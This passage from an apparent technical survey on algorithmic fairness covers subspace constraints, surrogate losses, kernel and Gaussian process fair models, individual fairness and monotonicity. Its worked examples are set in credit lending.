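Because the constraint is in the data, it also works with methods designed for other purposes. Donini and colleagues trained the Lasso, which sets most weights to zero, on the 279 features of the arrhythmia data. The ordinary Lasso, tuned for accuracy alone, had 79% accuracy and a gap of 11 points. On the reduced features, it had 77% accuracy and a gap of 3 points, and used about eight features. With half the training data, the gap rose to 15 points for the ordinary Lasso and stayed at 3 on the reduced features.

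### Fitting inside the subspace or projecting afterward

Training without the constraint and then moving the result into the fair subspace usually gives a different model from training within that subspace. For example, a lender that is not allowed to use marital status can delete that column and retrain, or train on every column and then set the weight on marital status to zero. If married applicants have higher incomes, retraining changes the weight on income, while zeroing leaves it unchanged.

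Centorrino, Florens and Loubes (2022), in *Fairness constraint in Structural Econometrics and Application to fair estimation*, compare three routes to a fair model. They write the fairness rule as $F\varphi=0$, where $F$ is a linear operator, and the unconstrained problem as an equation $K\varphi=r$ with solution $\varphi_\dagger$. In their setting the equation comes from instrumental variables, a technique for cases in which unobserved causes of the outcome also influence people's characteristics. The routes are:

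- **Project afterward:** find the fair function closest to $\varphi_\dagger$.
- **Fit within:** minimize $\|r-K\varphi\|^2$ over functions with $F\varphi=0$.
- **Penalize:** minimize $\|r-K\varphi\|^2+\rho\|F\varphi\|^2$ over all functions.

The difference appears even in ordinary least squares. Suppose a lender uses it to predict the profit on a loan from three uncorrelated features with variances 4, 1 and 1. The best unconstrained weights are (1, 1, 0.3), and the constraint is $w\cdot u=0$ with $u=(2,1,0)$ as before.

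| Model | Weights | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | (1, 1, 0.3) | 0 |
| Projected afterward | (−0.2, 0.4, 0.3) | 6.12 |
| Fitted within | (0.25, −0.5, 0.3) | 4.50 |
| Same score for everyone | (0, 0, 0) | 5.09 |

Projecting finds the fair model with the closest *weights*, whereas fitting finds the one with the closest *predictions*. Income varies most, so changing its weight changes the predictions most, but the projection doesn't account for this. The projected model does worse here than giving everyone the same score, which also satisfies the constraint. Nabi and colleagues' corrections are also projections, but they minimize the distance between predictions, so they find the best fair function.

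The two routes agree if

$$P K^*K P^\perp\varphi_\dagger=0,$$

where $P$ projects onto the fair functions, $P^\perp$ gives the part that projection removes, and $K^*$ is the adjoint of $K$. For least squares, $K^*K$ is the covariance matrix of the features, and the condition holds when they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Centorrino and colleagues simplify it to $KP^\perp\varphi_\dagger=0$, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

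They prove that as the penalty weight $\rho$ grows, the penalized model approaches the one fitted within the subspace and not the projected one.

In *Fair Kernel Learning*, Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017) add a penalty to kernel regression on a measure of dependence between predictions and sensitive attributes. The solution still takes a single matrix inversion. The method can handle several attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age. In a synthetic example, a penalized model that used the sensitive attribute could match the fairness of an ordinary model that omitted it, with about 30% less error.

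Centorrino and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people in two groups and required equal average predictions. Fitting within the subspace gave the two groups very similar distributions of predictions. When they projected afterward, the averages matched but the distributions still differed greatly, because the projection lowered predictions for some members of one group to offset high predictions for others.

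### Equal average scores and unequal decisions

Suppose repayers' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with variance 1 in the first group and 4 in the second. The constraint holds because the means are equal. If the lender approves applicants who score above 1, it approves 15.9% of repayers in the first group and 30.9% in the second. With a cutoff of −1, it approves 84.1% and 69.1%, so the first group now has the higher rate. The two rates are equal only at a cutoff of 0.

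Moving the cutoff is the same as changing the score's intercept, the constant added to every score. That constant cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, so the constraint doesn't limit it. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) make this objection in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, both to Donini and colleagues and to Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015). In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues measure unfairness by the covariance between group membership and an applicant's distance from the decision boundary, and their method limits this covariance. This covariance is proportional to the difference in average scores.

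Donini and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They proved that the gap in true positive rates is at most the gap from the linear loss plus a term

$$\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\sum_{g}\big|\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\operatorname{sign}f(x)-f(x)\mid y=1,A=g]\big|,$$

which is small when scores are on average close to the decisions, coded as 1 and −1. They measured values between 0.02 and 0.06 on their datasets. For the normal scores with a cutoff of 1, it is 0.47 and the true gap is 0.15, so the bound holds but is loose. Lohaus and colleagues reply that a lender can compute $\hat\Delta$ only after training, when it can measure the true gap directly and no longer needs a bound.

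They also argue that the relaxation has little effect on flexible models. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and one group's average score is 0.3 higher. A flexible model can equalize the averages by lowering the score of one person in that group by 300, which changes at most one decision. Lohaus and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained a kernel classifier on 1,000 people from the Adult data. Tightening the fairness tolerance did not change the disparity in decisions under light regularization, but it did under heavier regularization, which keeps the model simple.

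Kleindessner and colleagues found similar evidence in experiments. They changed principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data into the few directions that vary most, so that both groups have the same average in the compressed data. They reduced the 97 features of the Adult data to 10 and trained classifiers on those 10. The gaps below are differences between the groups in the rate of positive predictions.

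| Compressed data | Linear SVM: accuracy, gap | Kernel SVM: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 82.7%, 18 points | 93.6%, 16 points |
| Equal averages | 81.3%, 4 points | 93.4%, 16 points |
| Equal averages, similar covariances | 75.1%, 0 points | 86.9%, 9 points |

Equalizing the groups' average features removed most of the linear model's disparity but none of the kernel model's. Making the covariances similar helped the kernel model, but the linear model then did no better than predicting a low income for everyone. Kleindessner and colleagues prove that equal averages remove all information about group membership if each group's features are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. The scores with variances 1 and 4 don't meet that condition.

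In Donini and colleagues' tests, kernel models also had small gaps, between 1 and 7 points when group membership was an input. Tuning may partly explain this. They chose the setting with the smallest gap among those that reached at least 90% of the best accuracy, whereas Lohaus and colleagues tuned for accuracy alone. Lohaus and colleagues object that when settings are chosen for a small gap, the model's fairness may come from that choice and not from the constraint. But the ordinary SVM in the table of five datasets was tuned the same way and kept its large gaps, so the constraint clearly contributed for linear models.

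### Replies to the objection

Lohaus and colleagues' own remedy, SearchFair, minimizes

$$\hat R(f)+\lambda\,\tilde\phi(f)+\beta\,\Omega(f),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is a convex approximation of the disparity, with its sign kept, and $\Omega$ is a regularizer such as the sum of squared weights. The regularizer makes the objective strongly convex, so there is one best model for each $\lambda$. They prove that, under mild conditions, the true disparity changes continuously with $\lambda$. If one value favors group $a$ and another favors group $b$, some value in between gives exact parity, and SearchFair finds it by repeatedly halving the interval.

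Across six datasets, SearchFair found the fairest classifier or tied with a non-convex method. The guarantee does not cover accuracy, and on the Adult data, every method that reached demographic parity gave nearly everyone the same prediction. SearchFair also searches only a one-dimensional path through the hypothesis class and stops where the path crosses the fair set, so it can miss a more accurate fair model elsewhere.

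Other researchers keep the constraint and look for a better substitute for the cutoff. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace the error to applicants far from the decision boundary. An approved applicant with a score of 10 counts as 1 in the approval rate but as 10 in the average score. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1, the same applicant counts as almost 1. Yao and colleagues show that bounded substitutes limit both the error and its variability from sample to sample. Kim and colleagues prove that with their ramp function, the trained model satisfies the original constraint as the sample grows.

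Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, combine bounded substitutes with hard constraints. Suppose the substitute gives every applicant a value within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, on the correct side, and the disparity in these values is at most $\alpha$. The true disparity is then at most

$$\frac{\alpha+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

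Khatti and colleagues state the bound as $\alpha+\gamma$, which is slightly too strong. With $\gamma=0.1$, for example, the substitute disparity can be zero when the true one is 11 percentage points. To make $\gamma$ small, they steepen the sigmoid by multiplying its input by 50. An applicant whose predicted probability is more than 0.06 from the cutoff then gets a sigmoid value within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Applicants closer to the cutoff can still break the condition, and, as with $\hat\Delta$, a lender can count them only after training.

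Their experiments required one group's approval rate to be at least a given fraction of the other's, as in the American "four-fifths rule" for employment. Models trained with an ordinary sigmoid fell far short of that fraction, while those trained with the steep version matched it closely, even for a neural network on the Adult data. This answers the objection that a model can satisfy the relaxed constraint and still be very unfair. But the fair set is no longer a subspace, so the lender needs a specialized optimizer and has no guarantee of finding the best fair model.

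Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, ask when a penalized objective made of substitutes leads to the same decisions as the original. Their objective rewards a lender for decisions that are poor guesses of group membership. For demographic parity, when the model cannot see group membership, the best rule approves applicant $x$ if

$$\eta(x)-c-\lambda\big(\bar\eta(x)-\bar c\big)>0.$$

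Here $\eta(x)$ is the probability of repayment, $c$ is the ordinary cutoff, $\bar\eta(x)$ is the probability that the applicant belongs to the favored group, and $\bar c$ is that group's share of applicants. If $c=\bar c=0.5$, $\lambda=0.2$, and two applicants each have a 55% chance of repaying, the lender rejects the one with a 90% chance of belonging to the favored group and approves the one with a 10% chance.

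Song and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for the substitutes to produce this rule. The conditions jointly restrict the slopes of the two losses at zero, so a lender cannot choose the accuracy loss and the fairness loss independently. Logistic, hinge and exponential losses can meet the conditions. However, the theory allows any function of the applicant's features, and Kitagawa and colleagues give examples in which a sound loss leads to the wrong decisions once the class is limited to linear scores.

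### A fair subspace of a kernel space

Tan, Fredrikson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models*, keep the idea of a subspace but aim for scores that are independent of group membership, not just equal on average. They borrow a technique called sufficient dimension reduction, which looks for a few combinations of features that carry all the information about some variable. Here the variable is group membership, $A$. The method first finds directions, the columns of a matrix $B$, such that $A$ depends on the features $X$ only through $B^\top X$. It then keeps the directions $C$ that satisfy

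$$B^\top \operatorname{Var}(X)\,C=0,$$

so that the new features $C^\top X$ are uncorrelated with everything that predicts the group.

Suppose group membership depends only on income, income and savings have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and years at the address is unrelated to both. Then $B=(1,0,0)$ and $\operatorname{Var}(X)B=(1, 0.5, 0)$. The new features are savings minus half of income, and years at the address, so the lender discards income and the part of savings that income predicts. This is the same subspace that we got earlier from $u=(2,1,0)$. The two match because the difference in average features is proportional to $\operatorname{Var}(X)B$ when group membership depends on a single direction and the assumption in the next paragraph holds.

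Tan and colleagues prove that the new features are uncorrelated with group membership if $X$ has an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal. For full independence, they further assume that the new features and the group variable are jointly normal. A yes-or-no group label cannot be normal, but independence still follows if all the features are jointly normal, because $C^\top X$ is then independent of $B^\top X$, and the group depends on the features only through $B^\top X$. Tan and colleagues justify assuming near-normality by arguing that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to normal. If the data are not close to normal, scores can be uncorrelated with the group but differ in spread between groups, so decisions can still be unequal.

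The lender finds $B$ using all applicants for demographic parity and only repayers for equal opportunity. For equalized odds, it finds one set of directions among repayers and another among defaulters, and removes both.

With a kernel, the directions become functions of the form $\sum_i c_i\kappa(\cdot,x_i)$, and removing $m$ of them from a space built on $n$ borrowers leaves a fair subspace $\mathcal{F}$ of dimension $n-m$. A kernel is useful when group membership depends on the features in a complicated way, because capturing this dependence with linear directions might use up most of them and leave few for predicting repayment. In the extreme case where the method removes every direction, it gives all applicants the same score, which is fair but can't predict who will repay. A poorly chosen kernel therefore reduces accuracy but not fairness, as long as the removed directions capture all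 the information about the group.

### Choosing an angle between fairness and accuracy

Tan and colleagues apply the same technique to repayment to get a predictive subspace $\mathcal{G}$. They then build a model subspace $\mathcal{M}$ between $\mathcal{G}$ and $\mathcal{F}$. The user sets its position with a parameter $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, which is the smallest acceptable cosine of the angle between $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{F}$. Let $\sigma$ be the cosine of the largest angle between $\mathcal{G}$ and $\mathcal{F}$, which the lender can compute as the smallest singular value of a matrix that compares the two. The distances are

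$$d(\mathcal{M},\mathcal{F})=\sqrt{1-\max\{\epsilon^2,\sigma^2\}},\qquad d(\mathcal{M},\mathcal{G})=\max\Big\{0,\ \epsilon\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}-\sigma\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\Big\}.$$

The distance from the model subspace to either the fair subspace $\mathcal{F}$ or the predictive subspace $\mathcal{G}$ is the sine of the angle between the two subspaces. If $\sigma=0.6$, $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ are 53 degrees apart. Setting $\epsilon=0.9$ turns the model subspace toward $\mathcal{F}$, leaving it 26 degrees from $\mathcal{F}$ and 27 degrees from $\mathcal{G}$, at distances of 0.44 and 0.46. The models lie inside $\mathcal{F}$ when $\epsilon=1$ and stay in $\mathcal{G}$ when $\epsilon$ is at or below 0.6.

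A distance of 0.44 means that every model in $\mathcal{M}$ with norm 1 is within 0.44 of some function in $\mathcal{F}$. With the Gaussian kernel, the scores that the model and this function give any applicant then differ by at most 0.44. Tan and colleagues also use the formula in the other direction, to bound how closely $\mathcal{M}$ can approximate the best fair model. This works only if $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ have the same dimension. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, $\mathcal{M}$ needs only one dimension and $\mathcal{F}$ has $n-1$, so the best fair model may be far from $\mathcal{M}$.

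At $\epsilon=1$, the model subspace is what remains of the predictive directions after projection onto $\mathcal{F}$. The method thus combines two of Centorrino and colleagues' routes, since it projects to choose the directions and then fits the model within them. Like any projection of this kind, it can discard directions that would have been the most useful under the constraint.

### Fair Gaussian process priors

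A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which Bayesian methods use as a prior and update with data. Its covariance function determines which functions it can produce. Tan and colleagues start from a representation of such processes,

$$f(x)=\int\kappa(x,z)\,\nu(z)\,d\mu(z),$$

where $\nu$ is another Gaussian process and $\mu$ weights the points $z$. Functions of this form belong to the space that the kernel $\kappa$ generates. When they replace $\kappa$ with the kernel of $\mathcal{M}$, every function drawn from the prior lies in $\mathcal{M}$, and updating on data cannot move the model outside it. With $\epsilon=1$ and the distributional assumptions, every draw is fair. With a smaller $\epsilon$, the prior covers the compromise models instead.

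Tan and colleagues compared this prior with four other fair methods and an ordinary Gaussian process. On the Adult and COMPAS data, with gender as the protected attribute, the prior was generally more accurate at a given level of fairness. One competitor, which learns its features adversarially, came closer to equalized odds on COMPAS but was less accurate. On three regression datasets with two protected attributes each, such as race and age, the fair prior had lower error than the only competitor that could handle both. They measured fairness by the correlation between predictions and protected attributes. In regression, predictions can have zero correlation with a protected attribute and still vary more within one group than another, so these tests do not show that the predictions are independent of the protected attributes.

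The method cannot enforce a criterion that rules out constant scores, such as equal accuracy across groups or calibration, whatever kernel the lender uses. It requires the fair set to be a linear subspace, and every linear subspace contains the zero function, which gives all applicants the same score. If the groups repay at rates of 90% and 60%, a lender that approves everyone is right about 90% of one group and 60% of the other, and no single predicted probability is calibrated for both.

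## Restrictions on the shape of the function

The linear and kernel methods above let a lender train without a constraint, but only after it estimates the fair subspace from past borrowers. Other fairness rules limit the function itself, so the lender can fix the class of permitted scores before it sees any data. It can require that a score ignore group membership, differ little between similar applicants, or never fall as savings rise. These rules come closest to inductive bias in its usual sense, but they don't limit disparity, so the disparity that remains depends on who applies.

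### Leaving out the protected attribute

The simplest rule is that group membership may not affect the score. If $x$ stands for an applicant's other features, the permitted class is

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{blind}} = \{f\in\mathcal{H} : f(x,a)=f(x,b)\ \text{for all } x \text{ and all groups } a,b\}.$$

The lender only has to delete the group column, as with marital status. No applicant could then have got a higher score by belonging to another group. Cole and Williamson (2019) say in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* that such a score avoids "class resentment".

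Barring the function from using group membership does little about disparity when other features reveal the group. Dwork and colleagues call such features redundant encodings. Their examples include redlining, in which a bank refuses loans to a neighborhood because of who lives there, and a study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook.

A learning algorithm can exploit redundant encodings even if nobody intends it to. Under squared loss, the best score that ignores the group is

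$$f(x)=\sum_{a} P(A=a\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x, A=a].$$

Deleting $A$ leaves the probability of each group given the other features in the formula. Suppose a city has two equally large neighborhoods, and group $a$ makes up 90% of applicants in the north and 10% in the south. In both neighborhoods, 90% of group $a$ and 60% of group $b$ repay. A lender that knows only the neighborhood predicts 87% in the north and 63% in the south. The average score is then 84.6% in group $a$ and 65.4% in group $b$, so about 19 of the original 30 percentage points of disparity remain. Members of group $b$ in the south also score lower than those in the north, although they are equally likely to repay.

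*SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) shows the same problem on the Adult income data. One model's predictions almost never changed when someone's recorded race or gender changed, but its root-mean-square gap in true positive rates between men and women was still 14.5 points, compared with 17.9 for an ordinary model. Leaving out the attribute can also reduce accuracy when the same feature means different things in different groups.

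### Individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that ignoring group membership is a special case of individual fairness. If the distance between two applicants who differ only in their group is zero, the Lipschitz condition requires their scores to be equal.

Dwork and colleagues state the condition for any set of outcomes, such as several loan offers with different terms. Let $M(x)$ be the probability distribution over offers for applicant $x$. The requirement is

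$$D\big(M(x),M(x')\big)\le d(x,x')\quad\text{for all } x,x',$$

where $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. One choice of $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference in approval chances. For a fixed list of applicants, both the expected loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so the lender can find the best fair assignment by linear programming. With 1,000 applicants there are 499,500 pairs to constrain. The solution covers only those applicants, and extending it to new ones is a separate problem.

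The condition applies to chances of approval, so it effectively requires a lottery. If a lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5, applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite decisions, which the condition allows only if the distance between the two applicants is 1.

The similarity measure has to supply a distance for every pair of applicants, including pairs from different groups. With this choice of $D$, a distance of 0 means that the lender must treat the two applicants identically, and a distance of 1 puts no limit on how differently it treats them. Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could supply distances within a group, but expect comparisons between groups to need human judgment. Most of the ethical content is in the comparisons between groups. In the example, the measure removes the redundant encoding if it treats the two neighborhoods as equivalent,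 but permits redlining if it treats them as very different.

Later researchers have found further choices. According to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), an audit's result also depends on the radius within which two people count as similar, which many methods under-specify. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) notes that some methods enforce the condition only among close neighbors because checking every pair takes a lot of computation.

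With many features, the Lipschitz condition can be a weak inductive bias. Bullins, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings*, consider $m$ features scaled from 0 to 1, with the distance between two people equal to their largest difference in any one feature. The number of people whose scores the class can independently raise or lower by $\alpha$ grows like $\alpha^{-m}$. With ten features, halving $\alpha$ multiplies that number by about 1,000. Searching the class is also slow. When the lender looks for the fair score closest to a given baseline, the error after $T$ steps of the best possible method shrinks like $T^{-1/m}$, up to logarithmic factors, so with ten features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many steps.

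### When similar treatment implies similar approval rates

Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest difference in approval rates an individually fair lender can have between two groups equals the Earthmover distance between them, provided that $d$ is a metric with no distance above 1. The Earthmover distance is the least average distance that one group's members would have to move to match the other group's distribution of features.

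Suppose 60% of group $a$ and 30% of group $b$ have high savings, and the distance between high and low savings is 0.5. To make the groups match, 30% of one group has to move by 0.5, so the Earthmover distance is 0.15. The lender's approval rates for the two groups can therefore differ by at most 15 percentage points. They differ by that much if the lender gives applicants with high savings a 50-point better chance of approval. If equal shares of the two groups had high savings, the same class of rules would guarantee demographic parity.

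If the groups are far apart, adding a parity requirement can leave only useless rules. Suppose all of group $b$ and some of group $a$ have low credit scores, and the measure counts everyone with a low score as nearly identical. Parity requires group $b$ to get good offers as often as group $a$ does overall. The low-scoring members of group $a$ must then get the same treatment as group $b$, and so must the rest of group $a$, so the lender ends up treating everyone alike. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group and dropping it between groups. Their method matches members of group $b$ to members of group $a$ so that the total distance is as small as possible, and gives each person in group $b$ the treatment of their matches.

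### A learnable version of individual fairness

A lender that checks every pair in its sample can still get an unfair model, because the sample may contain nobody from some small part of the population. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, therefore allow a few violations. A predictor $f$ is $(\alpha,\gamma)$-approximately metric-fair if

$$P_{x,x'}\big(|f(x)-f(x')| > d(x,x')+\gamma\big)\le\alpha$$

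for two applicants drawn at random from the population. Here $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that the lender may treat unfairly, and $\gamma$ is a margin that does not count as unfair. Setting both to zero essentially restores the original condition.

This version can be learned from a sample. Suppose the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well it can fit random noise, is $r/\sqrt{n}$ on $n$ applicants. Rothblum and Yona prove that a sample of size

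$$n = O\!\left(\frac{r^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon_\alpha^2\,\epsilon_\gamma^2}\right)$$

is enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class that is $(\alpha,\gamma)$-fair on the sample is $(\alpha+\epsilon_\alpha,\gamma+\epsilon_\gamma)$-fair in the population. Halving both margins of error takes 16 times as many applicants. To make the pairs independent, the proof splits the sample into pairs that do not overlap, so 10,000 applicants supply 5,000 pairs.

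Finding the most accurate predictor is harder, because the set of approximately fair predictors is not convex. Rothblum and Yona instead limit the average amount by which a pair's difference in scores exceeds the distance between its members. The set of linear predictors that meet this limit is convex. If the average excess is at most $\alpha\gamma$, then the difference in scores exceeds the distance by more than $\gamma$ for at most a share $\alpha$ of pairs.

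The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee of accuracy. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the limit on the average excess is 0.005. The lender's model may violate fairness by more than 0.1 on 5% of pairs, but it is guaranteed to match the accuracy only of much fairer predictors, such as those that exceed a margin of 0.002 on at most 0.3% of pairs. Rothblum and Yona extend the method to logistic predictors by moving to a kernel space, but the computation required grows exponentially with how steep the predictors may be.

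Rothblum and Yona also show that requiring perfect fairness can make an easy problem intractable. In their construction, one similarity measure puts every two people at distance 1, so a lender may use a perfectly accurate rule. A second measure puts each person who would repay at distance 0 from a hidden counterpart who would default, so every fair rule is wrong half the time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the two measures apart. An efficient learner that must be perfectly fair can therefore do little better than guess under either measure, even though the first permits perfect accuracy. Rothblum and Yona concede that these measures are contrived.

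The lender doesn't need to check pairs of applicants if every function in the class is fair by construction. For example, linear predictors of the form $(1+w\cdot x)/2$ with $\|w\|\le 1$ give any two applicants scores that differ by at most half the Euclidean distance between their features. These predictors are all fair if the regulator's measure of how much two applicants differ is always at least half that distance.

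Approximate fairness is a distribution-dependent restriction, and it protects only groups that are large enough. If $\alpha=0.01$ and a minority makes up 0.4% of applicants, its members appear in about 0.8% of random pairs, so the lender could treat them all arbitrarily and still comply.

### Penalizing different treatment of similar people

Yurochkin and Sun turn individual fairness into a penalty, in a method they call SenSeI. It measures how much a model's output can change, on average, when similar people take the applicants' places:

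$$\phi(f)=\sup\ \mathbb{E}\big[d_Y(f(X),f(X'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[d(X,X')]\le\epsilon.$$

$X$ is a random applicant, $X'$ is the substitute, $d_Y$ measures the difference in output, and the supremum is over all ways of choosing substitutes. Training minimizes $R(f)+\rho\,\phi(f)$.

Yurochkin and Sun compare this measure to an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. The economists chose the substitution themselves, whereas SenSeI searches for the worst one. At each training step, it searches for a substitute that is close to each applicant but changes the output a lot, then adjusts the model to reduce that change. A multiplier on distance rises when the substitutes are on average more than $\epsilon$ away and falls when they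 are closer.

The similarity measure can come from data. For toxic comment detection, Yurochkin and Sun swapped identity words, as in "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", and ignored the directions in which the versions differed most. On the Adult data, they ignored race, gender and a direction that predicts gender, which also removes some redundant encodings.

The table compares SenSeI with ordinary training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each outcome. Consistency is the share of predictions that stayed the same when the experimenters swapped identity words, pronouns, or race and gender.

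| Task | Balanced accuracy, ordinary | Balanced accuracy, SenSeI | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, SenSeI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 80.7% | 79.1% | 62.1% | 77.3% |
| Occupation from a biography | 84.2% | 84.3% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| Income (Adult) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 86.5% | 96.3% |

Enforcing invariance did not reduce predictive performance on the biographies, but reduced it by six points on the income data. On the income data, SenSeI narrowed the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates between men and women from 17.9 points to 4.3, while the model that only ignored recorded race and gender narrowed it far less. The penalty averages over the population of applicants, so it depends on the distribution, although the Lipschitz condition behind it does not. Yurochkin and Sun prove that the penalty's value on a sample of size $n$ approaches its population value at a rate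 of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### How models enforce monotonicity

A monotonicity restriction needs only an ordering, not a distance. For a feature $z$ such as savings, it requires

$$f(x,z+\delta)\ge f(x,z)\quad\text{for all } x, z \text{ and } \delta>0.$$

A monotonicity constraint can require that an applicant with higher savings never get a lower score than an otherwise identical applicant. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) proposes such constraints for two ethical rules: not penalizing people for good attributes, and favoring the less fortunate when other things are equal.

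To make a linear score monotone in the required direction, the lender only has to fix the sign of a coefficient, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) does. Wang and Gupta use generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per feature. Each curve consists of straight segments through 20 points, so it is monotone exactly when the 20 values are in order. Whenever a training step breaks this order, the training algorithm restores it. Lattice models extend monotonicity constraints to features that interact. They store a value at each corner of a grid and interpolate between corners, and they are monotone in savings if the stored values never fall as savings increase.

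Cole and Williamson build the restriction into a neural network, which passes weighted sums through increasing functions, layer by layer. If every weight between savings and the output is positive, higher savings cannot lower the score. They therefore replace each raw weight $w$ by

$$\tau(w)=\begin{cases} w & \text{if } w>1,\\ e^{\,w-1} & \text{if } w\le 1,\end{cases}$$

which is always positive. Features with no natural order, such as age in the COMPAS data, keep unrestricted weights in the first layer. Training then adjusts the raw weights freely, and every network it can produce obeys the rule.

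Such a construction can exclude functions that the rule allows. With positive weights and the common activation function $\max(0,t)$, a network can represent only convex functions of the monotone features, so the score could never level off as savings rise. Cole and Williamson avoid this by using a bounded activation function.

Software for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, offers monotonicity as an option. Koklev (2025) explains in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that two popular programs enforce it by restricting the splits a tree may make and the values its leaves may take.

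### Accuracy and fairness of monotone models

Wang and Gupta trained models on 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam, using college grades (GPA) and scores on the law school admission test (LSAT). Without constraints, a neural network, boosted trees and a GAM all penalized some students for doing better. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, for example, the network predicted a better chance of passing for a GPA of 2.7 than for one of 3.5. Some combinations of grades and scores are rare, so a flexible model can fit noise there.

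| Model | Monotonicity constraints | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 2 | 94.97% |
| GAM | 0 | 94.89% |
| Neural network | 0 | 94.89% |
| Boosted trees | 0 | 94.80% |

The constraints removed the penalties without reducing accuracy. The 0.08-point difference between the two GAMs is about four students in the test set, too few to show an improvement. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, because 94.86% of the students passed and a model that predicts success for everyone would be about as accurate.

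On credit card data from Taiwan, an unconstrained GAM rated people five or six months behind on their bills as safer than people two or three months behind. With all 24 features, six constraints lowered test accuracy from 82.0% to 80.9%. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance because training accuracy barely changed, but about 70 extra errors among 6,000 test cases seems like a lot for chance alone.

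Koklev measured the loss in predictive performance more widely, for boosted trees on five credit datasets. Constraints reduced the area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above repayers, by roughly zero to 2.9%. The loss was usually below 0.2% on large datasets and reached 2% to 3% on smaller ones with many constrained features.

Cole and Williamson describe monotonicity as a regularizer that stops a model from fitting spurious dips in the data, and Wang and Gupta note that statisticians have long used it as one to improve predictions on new cases. But Wang and Gupta warn that a constraint adopted for ethical reasons may lower measured accuracy if the test data are biased too. In their example, a model learns to score résumés from past ratings that discriminate against older candidates. A monotone model cannot learn to mark down long experience the way an unconstrained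 model does, so its scores differ from test ratings that contain the same discrimination.

Monotonicity can also correct a side effect of parity. Cole and Williamson simulated admissions based on a single test score that predicts later performance almost perfectly and is more spread out in the majority group. They trained three networks to admit a fixed expected number of people with the best expected performance.

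| Network | Majority's odds of acceptance relative to the minority's | Can a higher score hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 2.58 | No |
| Parity penalty | 1.13 | Yes |
| Parity penalty and monotonicity | 1.11 | No |

The network with only the penalty gave everyone with a score between 0.9 and 4.0 a lower chance of acceptance than people with a score of 0.9. The majority's share of people grows as scores rise, so rejecting some high scorers brings the groups' acceptance rates closer. The monotone network reached about the same parity by lowering the score at which people start to have a chance and by making acceptance less certain for the highest scorers. The penalty produced the parity here, and monotonicity prevented the network from achieving it in one objectionable way, by giving some people a lower chance than others with lower scores.

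The same thing happened with real law school data. Women had higher grades and lower LSAT scores than men, so a network with a strong parity penalty often gave applicants a better chance if they reported a lower LSAT score. On the law school, COMPAS and German credit data, monotone networks were about as accurate as the alternatives at a given disparity, or slightly less accurate.

### What monotonicity implies for demographic parity

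*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) warns that in credit scoring "a monotonicity guarantee is not a fairness guarantee", because it limits the direction of a feature's effect and not error rates or calibration in each group. Even a rule that favors the poorer applicant in every comparison can favor richer applicants on average. Suppose 60% of richer and 30% of poorer applicants have high savings, and the lender uses these approval rates:

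| | Richer | Poorer |
|---|---|---|
| High savings | 80% | 85% |
| Low savings | 20% | 25% |
| All applicants | 56% | 43% |

This is Simpson's paradox. Wang and Gupta give a similar counterexample with law students. In it, scores never fall as poverty rises, but average scores drop by 1.2 points from one poverty level to the next.

They also prove a limit on how far this can go. Let $p_r(x)$ and $p_p(x)$ be the densities of the other features among richer and poorer applicants, and suppose $p_r(x)\le C\,p_p(x)$ for every $x$. If scores are never negative and $f(x,r)\le f(x,p)$ for all $x$, then

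$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid r]=\int f(x,r)\,p_r(x)\,dx\ \le\ \int f(x,p)\,p_r(x)\,dx\ \le\ C\int f(x,p)\,p_p(x)\,dx = C\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid p].$$

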